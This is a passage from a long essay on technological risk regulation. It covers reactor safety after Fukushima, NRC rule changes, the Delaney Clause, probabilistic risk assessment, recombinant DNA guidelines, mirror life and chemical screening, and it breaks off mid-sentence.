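Fukushima also showed that backups offer little protection when a single event can disable them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two generators has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood has disabled both, the total chance of losing both generators rises to about 11 in 10,000, almost all of it from the flood. A third generator in the same basement would hardly change the result. Putting one somewhere else, or building it differently, helps much more. At Fukushima,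 one air-cooled generator on higher ground survived, and operators used it to save two other reactors.

The AEC recognized this danger in 1971, when it adopted its general design criteria and listed failures with a common cause among the problems those criteria did not yet cover. The loss of power also weakened the next layer of defense, because without electricity the operators struggled to open the vents that would have relieved pressure on the containment.

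Mitigation also caused harm at Fukushima. More than 100,000 people left the surrounding area, and local authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the disaster's aftermath, many of them among elderly people who had to leave hospitals and care homes. Evacuation reduced radiation doses, but planners who treat it as a harmless last resort underestimate its risks.

### New rules and new reactors

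After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers changed the fuel and control rods in similar reactors to make a power surge less likely, and governments agreed to notify one another quickly of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after Fukushima and introduced stricter rules in 2013.

In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators in protected places and to show that they could cool the fuel after losing their normal power supply. It made the requirement permanent in 2019. Plants must be ready for a loss of power whatever causes it, so their safety depends less on predicting every possible cause, such as a particular flood or earthquake. The NRC also ordered stronger vents for containment structures like those at Fukushima.

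Passively safe reactors build the same idea into their design. They remove heat by gravity, evaporation and the natural circulation of water, without powered pumps. In Westinghouse's AP1000, water drains into the core from tanks above it. Steam condenses on the inside of a steel containment vessel while water from a tank on the roof cools the outside. The system can run for three days without outside power or operator action. Two AP1000s in Georgia began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Such a system would have helped during the blackout at Fukushima, but it still depends on some valves opening and on the tanks and pipes surviving whatever caused the emergency.

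Smaller reactors address the problem that ended the guarantee in 1966. In May 2025 the NRC approved a design by the American company NuScale whose modules each produce 250 megawatts of heat, about a thirteenth as much as the reactor in Brookhaven's 1965 analysis. Each module sits in a pool of water, which can absorb its leftover heat without pumps. A plant may have several modules, though, so its owner still has to show that one event cannot damage them all.

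Some developers want to do without a conventional containment building. They use fuel made of tiny ceramic-coated particles and rely on each particle to hold its own radioactive material. The NRC accepted the principle in 2018 under the name "functional containment." Engineers can test this kind of containment more directly than they can test a meltdown, by heating fuel samples in a furnace and measuring what leaks out. The approach would be vulnerable to a manufacturing fault that affected millions of particles at once.

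### The licensing overhaul of 2025 and 2026

American reactor rules are now changing faster than at any time since the 1970s. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the order gave the agency nine months to propose a rewrite of its regulations and until November 23, 2026, to finish it.

Part 53, a separate set of rules for new kinds of reactor, took effect in April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains that developers can choose whether to use it. Developers who use it get more freedom over design if they support their choices with risk analyses. This suits reactors for which the old rules about water and pipes make little sense, but a risk analysis, like the prevention strategy of 1967, covers only the failures that people have thought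 of.

The NRC (2026) proposed its broadest changes on July 1, covering almost every stage of a plant's life from design approval to decommissioning. They also affect the siting rules that grew out of the maximum credible accident. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports estimated savings of up to $1.86 billion and quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism."

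Intelligent trial and error allows regulators to relax rules when the evidence supports it, and the NRC has far more operating experience to draw on than the AEC had in 1967. But most of that experience comes from large water-cooled reactors, so it supports relaxing the rules for those more than for designs that few people have ever run. A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 fits the strategy more closely. It lets companies support an application with test results from government demonstration reactors, but they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

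In November the NRC also announced a narrower role for the advisory committee that began under Teller in 1947. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other issues important to safety. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant objections. Setting priorities is sensible when experts have limited time. But the committee raised the China syndrome in 1966 while reviewing larger versions of familiar reactors, before anyone had established that molten fuel threatened containment. Under the new rule, somebody would have to recognize such an issue as important before the committee took it up.

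## Deciding how cautious to be and who must prove safety

A cautious regulator decides separately how bad a case to design for and who bears the burden of proof. The AEC required containment buildings to withstand the worst credible accident, not just the most likely ones. Whoever bears the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses if nobody can. Early in the twentieth century, a government that wanted to stop a new activity usually had to prove that it was dangerous. In the mid-1970s, biologists who wanted to splice genes had to show that their experiments were safe. Morone and Woodhouse saw a long shift toward putting the burden on those who want to proceed, but they treated where it should fall as a matter of judgment.

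### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress made both decisions about as strictly as it could. The Delaney Clause, a provision of American food law, banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. It made no exception for weak carcinogens, tiny amounts or additives with large benefits. Its supporters assumed that anything that causes cancer in animals also causes it in people. This is not always true, but they argued that it was better to err on the side of caution with food additives.

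A rule against any trace of a substance depends on how small a trace chemists can find. In UC Davis' *Scrapping Delaney is good policy, toxicologist says*, Carl Winter explains that detection methods were much cruder in 1958, whereas modern laboratories routinely find residues of a few parts per billion. One part per billion is a millionth of a gram in a kilogram of food. Better instruments thus made the Delaney clause stricter even when the food had not changed. Morone and Woodhouse expected chemists to find something objectionable in virtually all food. Regulators rarely applied the clause, and manufacturers went on using saccharin and nitrites, both suspected carcinogens.

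The clause caused particular trouble with pesticides, because the law treated cancer-causing residues on raw and processed foods differently. According to Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to remove the difference in 1988 by starting to exempt pesticides with insignificant cancer risks, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the wording of the clause did not allow such exemptions. Congress changed the law in 1996 so that residues in all foods had to meet a single standard, "a reasonable certainty of no harm," according to the EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*. Winter welcomed the change partly because the old ban had discouraged the development of new, much less risky pesticides.

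The clause itself survived. Turner (1998) pointed out in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* that it appears in three statutes, and MacArthur (1996) noted in *Food Quality Protection Act limits Delaney Clause* that it still applied to food and color additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration relied on it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that the agency said does not occur in humans.

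### A numerical safety goal

Reactor regulators could not demand zero risk once they had stopped guaranteeing containment. After Three Mile Island, several inquiries urged the NRC to state how much risk it would accept. In February 1982 it proposed that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbors' risk of being killed in an accident. Morone and Woodhouse worked out what this meant for a plant with 200 people living within a mile:

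1. About 5 in every 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year.
2. Among 200 people, that comes to 0.1 deaths a year, or one every ten years.
3. The reactor may add 0.1 percent of that, which is 0.0001 deaths a year, or one expected death every 10,000 years.

If every fatal accident killed ten people, the yearly chance of one could be no higher than 1 in 100,000. For accidents that killed a hundred, the limit would be 1 in a million.

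The NRC proposed the same 0.1 percent limit for cancer deaths among people within fifty miles. This allowed an average of three deaths per reactor per year, or 13,500 over thirty years across 150 reactors. Critics thought that was far too many, but a stricter limit would have drawn protests from the industry. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* records that the final policy, issued in August 1986 after a trial period, counted only people within ten miles. That made the limit harder to meet, because people closer to a plant face a higher average risk.

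Even if everyone had accepted the numbers, someone would still have had to show that a reactor met them. Suppose that a fatal accident has the same small chance, *p*, of happening in each year that a reactor runs. The chance of seeing no such accident in *T* reactor-years is then:

e^(−pT)

To be 95 percent confident that a reactor's yearly chance of a fatal accident is below a limit *p*, observers need about 3/*p* reactor-years without one. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because reactors exactly at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of running that long without a fatal accident. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the rule requires 30,000 reactor-years, or 300 years for an industry of 100 reactors. A single fatal accident would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, calculated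 that all the world's power reactors together had run for only 14,766 reactor-years by the end of 2011.

When evidence accumulates this slowly, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. If 100 reactors ran for thirty years and killed nobody, their owners could say with 95 percent confidence only that each reactor's yearly chance of a fatal accident was below 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. Their opponents couldn't show that the chance was above the limit either. The reactors would all have to close if the owners had to prove safety from experience, but they could all stay open if the opponents had to prove danger.

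### Calculating the chance of a rare accident

The NRC's alternative was probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the failures that would lead to it. One of its main tools is the fault tree. *The Origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces fault trees to Bell Labs, which created them in 1962 for the American ballistic missile program, and reproduces an early example about a household water heater.

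The analyst starts with the unwanted event, a burst tank, and works backward. The tank bursts only if the relief valve fails to open and the burner fails to shut off. The burner fails to shut off if the temperature sensor, the controller or the gas valve breaks. Suppose, for illustration, that the relief valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck when needed and that each of the other three parts has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. The yearly chance of a burst tank is then about 0.001 × (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 3 in 100,000. The analyst can estimate this from records of faulty valves, sensors and controllers, without any records of burst tanks.

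An estimate of the risk is too low if one cause can disable two safeguards, as when the flood disabled the generators at Fukushima, or if the analyst has overlooked a possibility, such as an owner plugging a dripping relief valve.

Early attempts to estimate the probability of reactor accidents had gone badly. According to Wellock, a contractor working for the AEC in the 1960s could not rule out a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation. Another estimate put the chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down during a common type of malfunction at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

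In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to do better. About sixty people worked on the project over three years. They used event trees to follow an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, through the success or failure of each safety system, and fault trees to estimate how likely each system was to fail. The resulting NRC *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called the Rasmussen report, put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 a year for 100 reactors. It estimated that most melts would kill nobody. It put the yearly chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill a thousand or more people at 1 in a million, the same as its figure for a meteor striking an American population center.

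Critics attacked the calculations and the confident tone of the executive summary. The NRC appointed a review panel, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The panel found the probabilities' margins of error "greatly understated," partly because data were scarce and partly because nobody could quantify failures with a common cause. In its statement on the Lewis review (1979), the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it still supported wider use of the method.

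Three Mile Island melted down two months later. The Rasmussen report had identified small leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, so it had been useful for finding weak points even though its estimate of the total risk was doubtful. An NRC history of the report credits the accident with reviving risk assessment.

Later experience casts more doubt on the total. Rose and Sweeting counted four core-melt accidents at power reactors by the end of 2011, treating the three melted cores at Fukushima as one accident because they had the same cause. That is one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. If the true rate had been Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000, the chance of four or more such accidents would have been about 0.7 percent. Rasmussen studied American water-cooled reactors, however, and two of the four accidents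 involved very different designs, so the comparison is not quite fair to him. The United States had one melt in 3,731 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one would have been about 17 percent, so the American record alone can't rule out his estimate. Even so, a few accidents can discredit a low estimate long before an accident-free record could confirm it.

Analysts have since added accident paths that the Rasmussen team missed or treated briefly. The NRC gives the example of fire, which analysts began to model in detail after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. In 1990 the commission said that the plants it had sampled appeared to do better than the safety goals required, but that the uncertainties were too large to use such numbers as licensing standards. It told its staff to consider the goals when writing regulations, and called a core-damage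 chance below 1 in 10,000 a year a useful benchmark. Morone and Woodhouse had written in 1986 that the goals had no impact on regulation. That was premature, but they were right that the goals would not end arguments about whether a particular reactor was safe enough.

### The objection to "trial without error"

Winter's complaint about the Delaney Clause illustrates a more general objection. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticized the demand for "trial without error," under which nobody may introduce a technology until its developers have solved the problems it might create. He argued that this demand makes people less safe because most technologies both cause and prevent harm, and often nobody can tell beforehand which effect will be larger. Blocking every trial that might go wrong therefore also blocks some improvements in safety. These losses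 attract little attention because nobody can identify the people whom a missing medicine or a safer pesticide would have saved. Lost economic growth also makes people less safe, since richer societies can afford better health care and recover more easily from disasters. Wildavsky preferred to accept small dangers and learn from them to avoid larger ones.

The precautionary principle is the best-known statement of the opposing view, but it has several versions. Under the version that governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to proceed to prove safety first. Wildavsky's objection is much more damaging to these than to the Rio version, which allows costs to be weighed.

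Defenders of precaution also deny that it requires a ban. The Hastings Center's *“Off Ramps Rather than Barricades” in Governance of Emerging Technologies* summarizes an article in *Science* whose lead author, Gregory Kaebnick, had served on a National Academies committee on gene drives. A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring inherit it. It might eliminate mosquito-borne diseases but might also damage an ecosystem. The committee recommended "targeted but meaningful measures" against specific dangers. Kaebnick and his coauthors described a path toward possible release with checkpoints and chances to turn back.

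The chance to correct a mistake may disappear once somebody releases a self-spreading gene drive. If it damages an ecosystem, people will find out too late to recall the animals. Wildavsky's argument for trial and error is weak here because it depends on each trial posing little danger. But refusing to release the drive could also do irreversible harm. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and a later release would not bring back any whom the drive would have saved. A rule against all irreversible harm would forbid both releasing the drive and withholding it.

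How cautious to be depends on how far the harm could spread, and on whether people can learn more without risking that harm. Researchers can study gene drives in caged insects, or design drives that die out after a few generations. Wildavsky's argument supports trials like these, and defenders of precaution have little reason to oppose them. The case for holding back is strongest for a release that could spread without limit, and much weaker for a trace of pesticide in food, where the possible harm is limited and a ban may keep a more dangerous product in use.

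### Attacking egregious risks first

Morone and Woodhouse thought that regulators, activists and professional risk assessors spent too much time asking "how safe is safe enough?" about hazards already under fairly good control. They recommended starting with egregious risks, those clearly worse than others even after allowing for uncertainty. EPA rules at the time required companies to contain hazardous chemical waste for 30 years and radioactive waste for 10,000, although some of the chemical waste was longer-lived. Radon gas in an average home posed a greater cancer risk than most dangerous chemicals but was still unregulated in 1986. Nobody needed a precise risk estimate to see that the Bhopal plant was unsafe, because the cooling unit on the chemical tank was off, the equipment for burning escaping gas was out of service, and the spare tank was full.

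They supported the argument with a table of what various measures cost per life saved. The figures below come from that table and are now only of historical interest.

| Measure | Estimated cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Cancer screening | $10,000 or more |
| Seat belts | $80,000 |
| Emergency core cooling in reactors | $100,000 |
| Highway safety programs | $140,000 |
| Automobile air bags | $320,000 |
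| Reactor containment buildings | $4 million |
| Workplace limits on benzene | $300 million |
| Hydrogen recombiners in reactors | $3 billion |

Hydrogen recombiners, which remove explosive gas after an accident, cost more than 20,000 times as much per life saved as highway safety programs. The reactor figures depend on estimates of accident risk that Morone and Woodhouse distrusted. If serious accidents were five times as likely as the analysts assumed, a containment building would cost $800,000 per life saved instead of $4 million, which would look much more reasonable. The recombiners would still cost $600 million per life saved. This supports the claim that regulators can act on the largest discrepancies without settling every dispute about probabilities.

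*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995) later found similar gaps. It compared measures by their cost per year of life saved, so its figures are not directly comparable with the older ones. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

Knowing about such gaps does not redirect spending, because a utility that avoids buying a recombiner does not spend the savings on highways, and different agencies set the rules for each. Morone and Woodhouse suggested that Congress authorize all spending on risk reduction together, so that the proposals would have to compete.

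Ranking measures by cost per life saved also favors protection against hazards that kill people regularly, because analysts can count the deaths. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the estimate may be little more than a guess. Morone and Woodhouse therefore wanted society to apply the basic strategies for averting catastrophe to as many hazards as possible before paying to refine the protection against any one of them.

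## Testing the danger and relaxing the rules in recombinant DNA research

Biologists who worried about recombinant DNA had an easier problem than the NRC, which could not wait 30,000 reactor-years to find out whether reactors met its safety goal. The biologists could test much of what they feared in a laboratory, often within weeks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) started with strict rules in 1976 and had withdrawn most of them by 1982.

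### From a cancelled experiment to the NIH guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, described the plan at a summer course, and the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the NIH during the controversy that followed, wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Pollack feared "a real disaster" if a virus then in laboratory use turned out to cause cancer in people. Berg consulted other colleagues, postponed that part of the work and never resumed it.

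Within two years, biologists had found much easier ways to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. It also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stronger containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner urged them to add "biological containment," which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped call for the pause but now wanted to end it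 without such detailed restrictions.

The NIH guidelines, issued in June 1976, prohibited six classes of experiment, including any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment, although the NIH could grant exceptions. For all other experiments, they set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* compared the lowest physical level to an ordinary hospital laboratory. At the highest, scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. The lowest biological level relied on K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had used for decades, and the higher levels used weakened versions of it.

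Physical and biological containment were unlikely to fail together, because an accident that broke a laboratory's seals would not make the bacteria inside any hardier.

### What the tests could show

An epidemic would have required the bacteria to escape the laboratory and survive, the bacteria or their new DNA to spread, and the DNA to make its carrier dangerous. Researchers could study each step separately.

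Bacteria were most likely to escape from a laboratory if a worker swallowed some without noticing. In at least four sets of studies, volunteers deliberately swallowed K-12, in doses of up to ten billion bacteria. All the bacteria died within a few days, and researchers found none in the volunteers' stools. This was good evidence about healthy people on normal diets, but weaker evidence about people taking antibiotics, which can help a new strain settle in the gut. Infectious disease experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 listed antibiotics, starvation and low stomach acid among the conditions that still needed testing.

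Over two years, another group of researchers took stool samples from 64 people who worked with K-12. The workers took only standard precautions, and the researchers never found the strain. This showed what happened in everyday practice, but the sample was small. By the rule of three, finding no cases among 64 people gives 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 5 percent of such workers would pick up the strain in two years, assuming the samples would have revealed it.

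Evidence about spread came mostly from experience. Geneticists had worked with K-12 for more than thirty years without a known illness. A review of almost 4,000 infections caught in laboratories found only two involving any kind of *E. coli*, and neither patient had infected anyone else. These records could not show how K-12 would behave with foreign DNA inside it.

To find out, the NIH paid for what it called a worst-case experiment, in which researchers tried to create a dangerous organism. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice in thirteen experimental combinations. Only one combination made mice ill, and it made them ill much less often than the virus alone would have. In a related series of experiments, hamsters developed no tumors under normal conditions but developed some under less likely ones.

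Most scientists found the mouse results reassuring, because laboratories studying the virus would be safer handling its DNA inside K-12 than handling the virus itself. Critics pointed out that the one positive result demonstrated a route to infection that had not existed before. The experiment supported lower containment for this kind of work, but it also showed that the hazard was real under some conditions.

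Some opponents did not want the experiment to take place, and in 1978 a plaintiff asked a federal court to stop it at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In *Mack v. Califano*, Smith (1978) held that the NIH had taken the required "hard look" at research under its guidelines.

Analysts also considered a case in which every safeguard failed. They supposed that bacteria engineered to make insulin had escaped, replaced all the normal *E. coli* in someone's gut and produced as much insulin as they could. Even then, the analysts expected little or no effect on the person. This approach avoids the main weakness of a reactor risk assessment, which is the need to estimate how likely each failure is. The result applies only to insulin, although the analysts thought that most experiments would pose little problem even with more active proteins.

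The evidence about each step was incomplete but more persuasive in combination, because an organism would have to survive, spread and be dangerous to cause an epidemic. These conditions were probably not fully independent, though, since a hardier organism would be better at both surviving and spreading.

### How the NIH relaxed the rules

Johnson (1982) listed the revisions for Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. *E. coli* K-12 mattered most because about 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies used it.

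| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments and exemptions for the least hazardous |
| January 1980 | Less physical containment for many K-12 experiments, with notice only to a local committee |
| November 1980 | Less physical containment for work with other organisms |
| July 1981 | Exemption of most K-12 experiments |
| April 1982 | No experiments prohibited outright |

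The link between evidence and rules is clearest in the first revision. At Falmouth, the experts had agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. The NIH then reduced the biological containment for K-12 experiments to the lowest level. It announced the results of the worst-case experiment in 1979, and Talbot wrote that NIH-funded risk experiments provided part of the scientific support for the changes over time. The 1981 exemption also originated in a letter from members of the local committees that supervised the research.

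The NIH did not strictly follow the order of protection, testing and revision. It completed its formal risk-assessment plan in September 1979, nine months after the first big relaxation of its rules. Those rules had also slowed the testing. In a later memoir, Fredrickson wrote that the restrictions adopted at Asilomar had "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to measure the risks, because some of the answers could come only from the restricted experiments. A regulator who begins with strict limits therefore needs to allow experiments that test the danger.

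The 1976 guidelines also lacked a procedure for changing them. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, argued in the memoir's foreword that this may have been a bigger problem than their strictness. From December 1978, anyone could propose a change. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before the committee debated it in public, and the NIH director made the final decision. The guidelines were then revised about every three months. Walters thought the whole episode had set the research back by two or three years at most.

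In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organizers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed going further by turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The advisory committee considered the idea for months and then voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The NIH had dropped most of its restrictions by then, but it kept the power to review certain experiments and to tighten the rules if something went wrong.

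Nothing did. By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms without demonstrating an actual hazard.

### Scientists regulating themselves

Morone and Woodhouse attributed the outcome to the hazard being easier to contain and test than a reactor meltdown. Once the tests showed that K-12 was unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, anyone who still predicted an epidemic needed evidence of their own. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on the research in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house.

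Critics offered a less flattering explanation, that scientists had discussed the dangers freely until outsiders threatened to regulate them, and had then united to defend themselves. The NIH both funded and regulated the research, so its grantees had a reason not to antagonize it. Its advisory committee began with fourteen members, all scientists. In a letter circulated at Asilomar, the activist group Science for the People had argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own.

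Morone and Woodhouse agreed that self-interest had probably played some part. But the Atomic Energy Commission had also funded and regulated nuclear power, yet scientists argued about reactor safety for decades. Researchers can also make their names by proving a consensus wrong.

The findings of a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, provide some independent support for the NIH's position. The city council suspended the higher-risk work at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and asked the board to investigate. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions.

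The NIH's power over grants also made its rules easier to enforce. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorized genetic treatment on two patients in 1980, the agency penalized him through his funding. It had no such power over private companies, which followed the guidelines voluntarily. In late 1978 the NIH had enlarged the advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health. By then the public argument was fading. Walters thought the NIH's combination of funding and oversight had worked reasonably well, but still saw good reasons to separate the two in future.

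The most specific complaint concerned the worst-case experiment. The historian Susan Wright found a transcript of the 1976 meeting where virologists planned it. According to Grist, the virologists chose weakened bacteria over ones more likely to infect the animals, partly because they worried about the political effect of a bad result. One of them called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology."

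This is a serious objection to calling the experiment a worst case and to citing it as proof that gene splicing in general is safe. It is a weaker objection to relaxing the rules for K-12, because the guidelines required weakened laboratory strains and most researchers used them. The NIH had less direct evidence when it eased the rules for other organisms.

Others thought the scientists had asked too narrow a question. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer, quoted in Inf'OGM (2025), complained in 1975 that the participants at Asilomar had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications, including the eventual genetic engineering of humans. The advantage of the narrow question was that experiments could answer it, but tests of whether bacteria survive in a worker's gut could not settle whether anyone should release engineered organisms on purpose or alter human genes.

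Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, reported that the NIH formally replaced the committee in December 2019, with little public notice. In 2025, more than 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes a much broader group than in 1975, with policymakers, social scientists, artists and 60 younger participants. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argued that the lasting legacy of the 1975 meeting was scientific self-regulation, which protected researchers' autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust. Michigan Public (2025) reported the view that genetic tools are now too cheap and widespread for another meeting like the first.

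### Mirror life

Participants at the anniversary meeting discussed creating mirror life, a trial that many scientists think nobody should begin. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things consistently use one form of each. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes mirror life as a hypothetical organism, such as a bacterium, built from proteins and nucleic acids of the opposite handedness. Some scientists fear that it could evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants.

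Nobody can make a mirror organism yet, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites estimates that it is more than ten years away. In December 2024 an international group of scientists called for a moratorium and a public discussion, but other researchers doubted that it was wise to raise the alarm so early. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

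K-12 was much easier to test than mirror bacteria would be. Biologists already had decades of experience with it and could add foreign DNA a little at a time. The most important question about mirror bacteria is whether they would survive and spread outside a laboratory, and researchers could not test that directly without first making some. A secure laboratory would reduce the chance of an escape, but a single escape might be irreversible. Researchers could try to build a weakened version, as Brenner proposed for *E. coli*, but success might also help somebody else build a stronger one.

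Prohibition is therefore a more reasonable starting point for mirror bacteria than it was for most recombinant DNA research. It would also disrupt relatively little current work. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists who issued the warning, some of whom had given up such research themselves, believe nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria. Several American funders have said they will not pay for such work.

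A ban would not have to cover individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Drug developers value them because they seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses, the same properties that make a whole mirror organism worrying. Studies of these molecules could test the fears about immunity. But some of this work might make it easier to build a mirror cell, so scientists disagree about which work to allow. A moratorium would also be harder to lift than the 1974 one, which lasted about seven months, because reassuring results from molecules would not show that a living mirror organism was safe.

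The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, urged American policymakers to work on legislation and treaties at the same time, because these take so long, and regarded countermeasures as a limited fallback. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield (November 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror organisms. Detection could reveal an escape sooner, but people would still need a way to stop the spread.

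## Choosing what to test first among toxic chemicals

Biologists testing whether gene splicing was dangerous could begin with one bacterium, K-12, because most of the research used it. By the 1980s, regulators of toxic chemicals had more than sixty thousand substances to choose from. For most of the preceding century, companies had put chemicals on the market without regulators selecting any for testing, and governments had stepped in only if people noticed harm.

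### Trial and error with pesticides

Under American laws of 1906 and 1910, federal agencies could seize a contaminated product only after a company had begun selling it across state lines. They then had to prove in court that it exceeded the legal limits. Until 1947, pesticide makers could sell a product without first submitting toxicity tests.

The first popular insecticides contained arsenic, and some of it stayed on sprayed fruit. In 1919 Boston's health department began seizing apples and pears from western states, some with more than twenty times the residue that world markets accepted. The Department of Agriculture spent a decade trying to educate growers, with little success. Then, in late 1925, a British family fell ill after eating American apples, and British newspapers published nearly a thousand articles, editorials and cartoons about contaminated fruit. Britain threatened an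 embargo, and American shippers took steps to limit the arsenic on exported fruit. Fruit sold in the United States improved more gradually, because the farm lobby was strong in Congress.

Other errors took anywhere from two years to several decades to show.

| Error | Approximate time before clear feedback | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenic built up in orchard soil | 60 years | Young trees struggled and yields fell |
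| DDT accumulated in wildlife | 25 years | Birds and fish died |
| A Virginia factory discharged the pesticide kepone into a river | 3 years | Factory workers developed brain and liver disorders |
| Houseflies in Sweden became resistant to DDT | 2 years | Spraying no longer killed them |

People responded fastest when an error cost them money. Orchardists needed bees, exporters needed the British market, and farmers needed insecticides that still killed insects. By the mid-1970s more than three hundred pest species had become resistant to at least one pesticide, which pushed scientists to look for less persistent chemicals and biological controls. Damage to wildlife threatened fewer livelihoods, and many people saw the pattern only after Rachel Carson collected hundreds of incidents in *Silent Spring* in 1962.

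Morone and Woodhouse judged that these corrections had left most people safer from pesticides than a generation or two earlier. In 1970, residues of DDT and similar chemicals in food came uncomfortably close to the official limits. By the 1980s, the expected daily intake of malathion, a less persistent pesticide, was below 1 percent of its limit. But they thought the harm done in the meantime had been substantial and perhaps partly irreversible.

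The method worked fairly well because there were few pesticides to watch. Farmers used only about six hundred chemicals, and fewer than a third of them accounted for most of the use. Farmers sprayed them in the open and inspected the results every season. A hundred times as many chemicals were in commercial use, many of them in solvents, dyes and plastics. Workers could develop cancer twenty years after handling one of these chemicals, perhaps without ever having known its name.

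### Screening new chemicals

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to try to prevent the problem. A White House advisory council had reported in 1971 that companies were introducing about a thousand new compounds each year. An EPA official later told Congress that 10 to 20 percent of them posed environmental threats, which would mean 100 to 200 new hazards a year.

A Senate committee argued that the best time to stop a dangerous chemical is before anyone manufactures it, when a ban eliminates the fewest jobs and costs the least money. Its example was vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastic. By the time its dangers became known, the industry built on it accounted for 1 percent of the country's gross national product.

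The law therefore required a "premanufacture notice" for each new chemical, which the EPA reviewed in stages:
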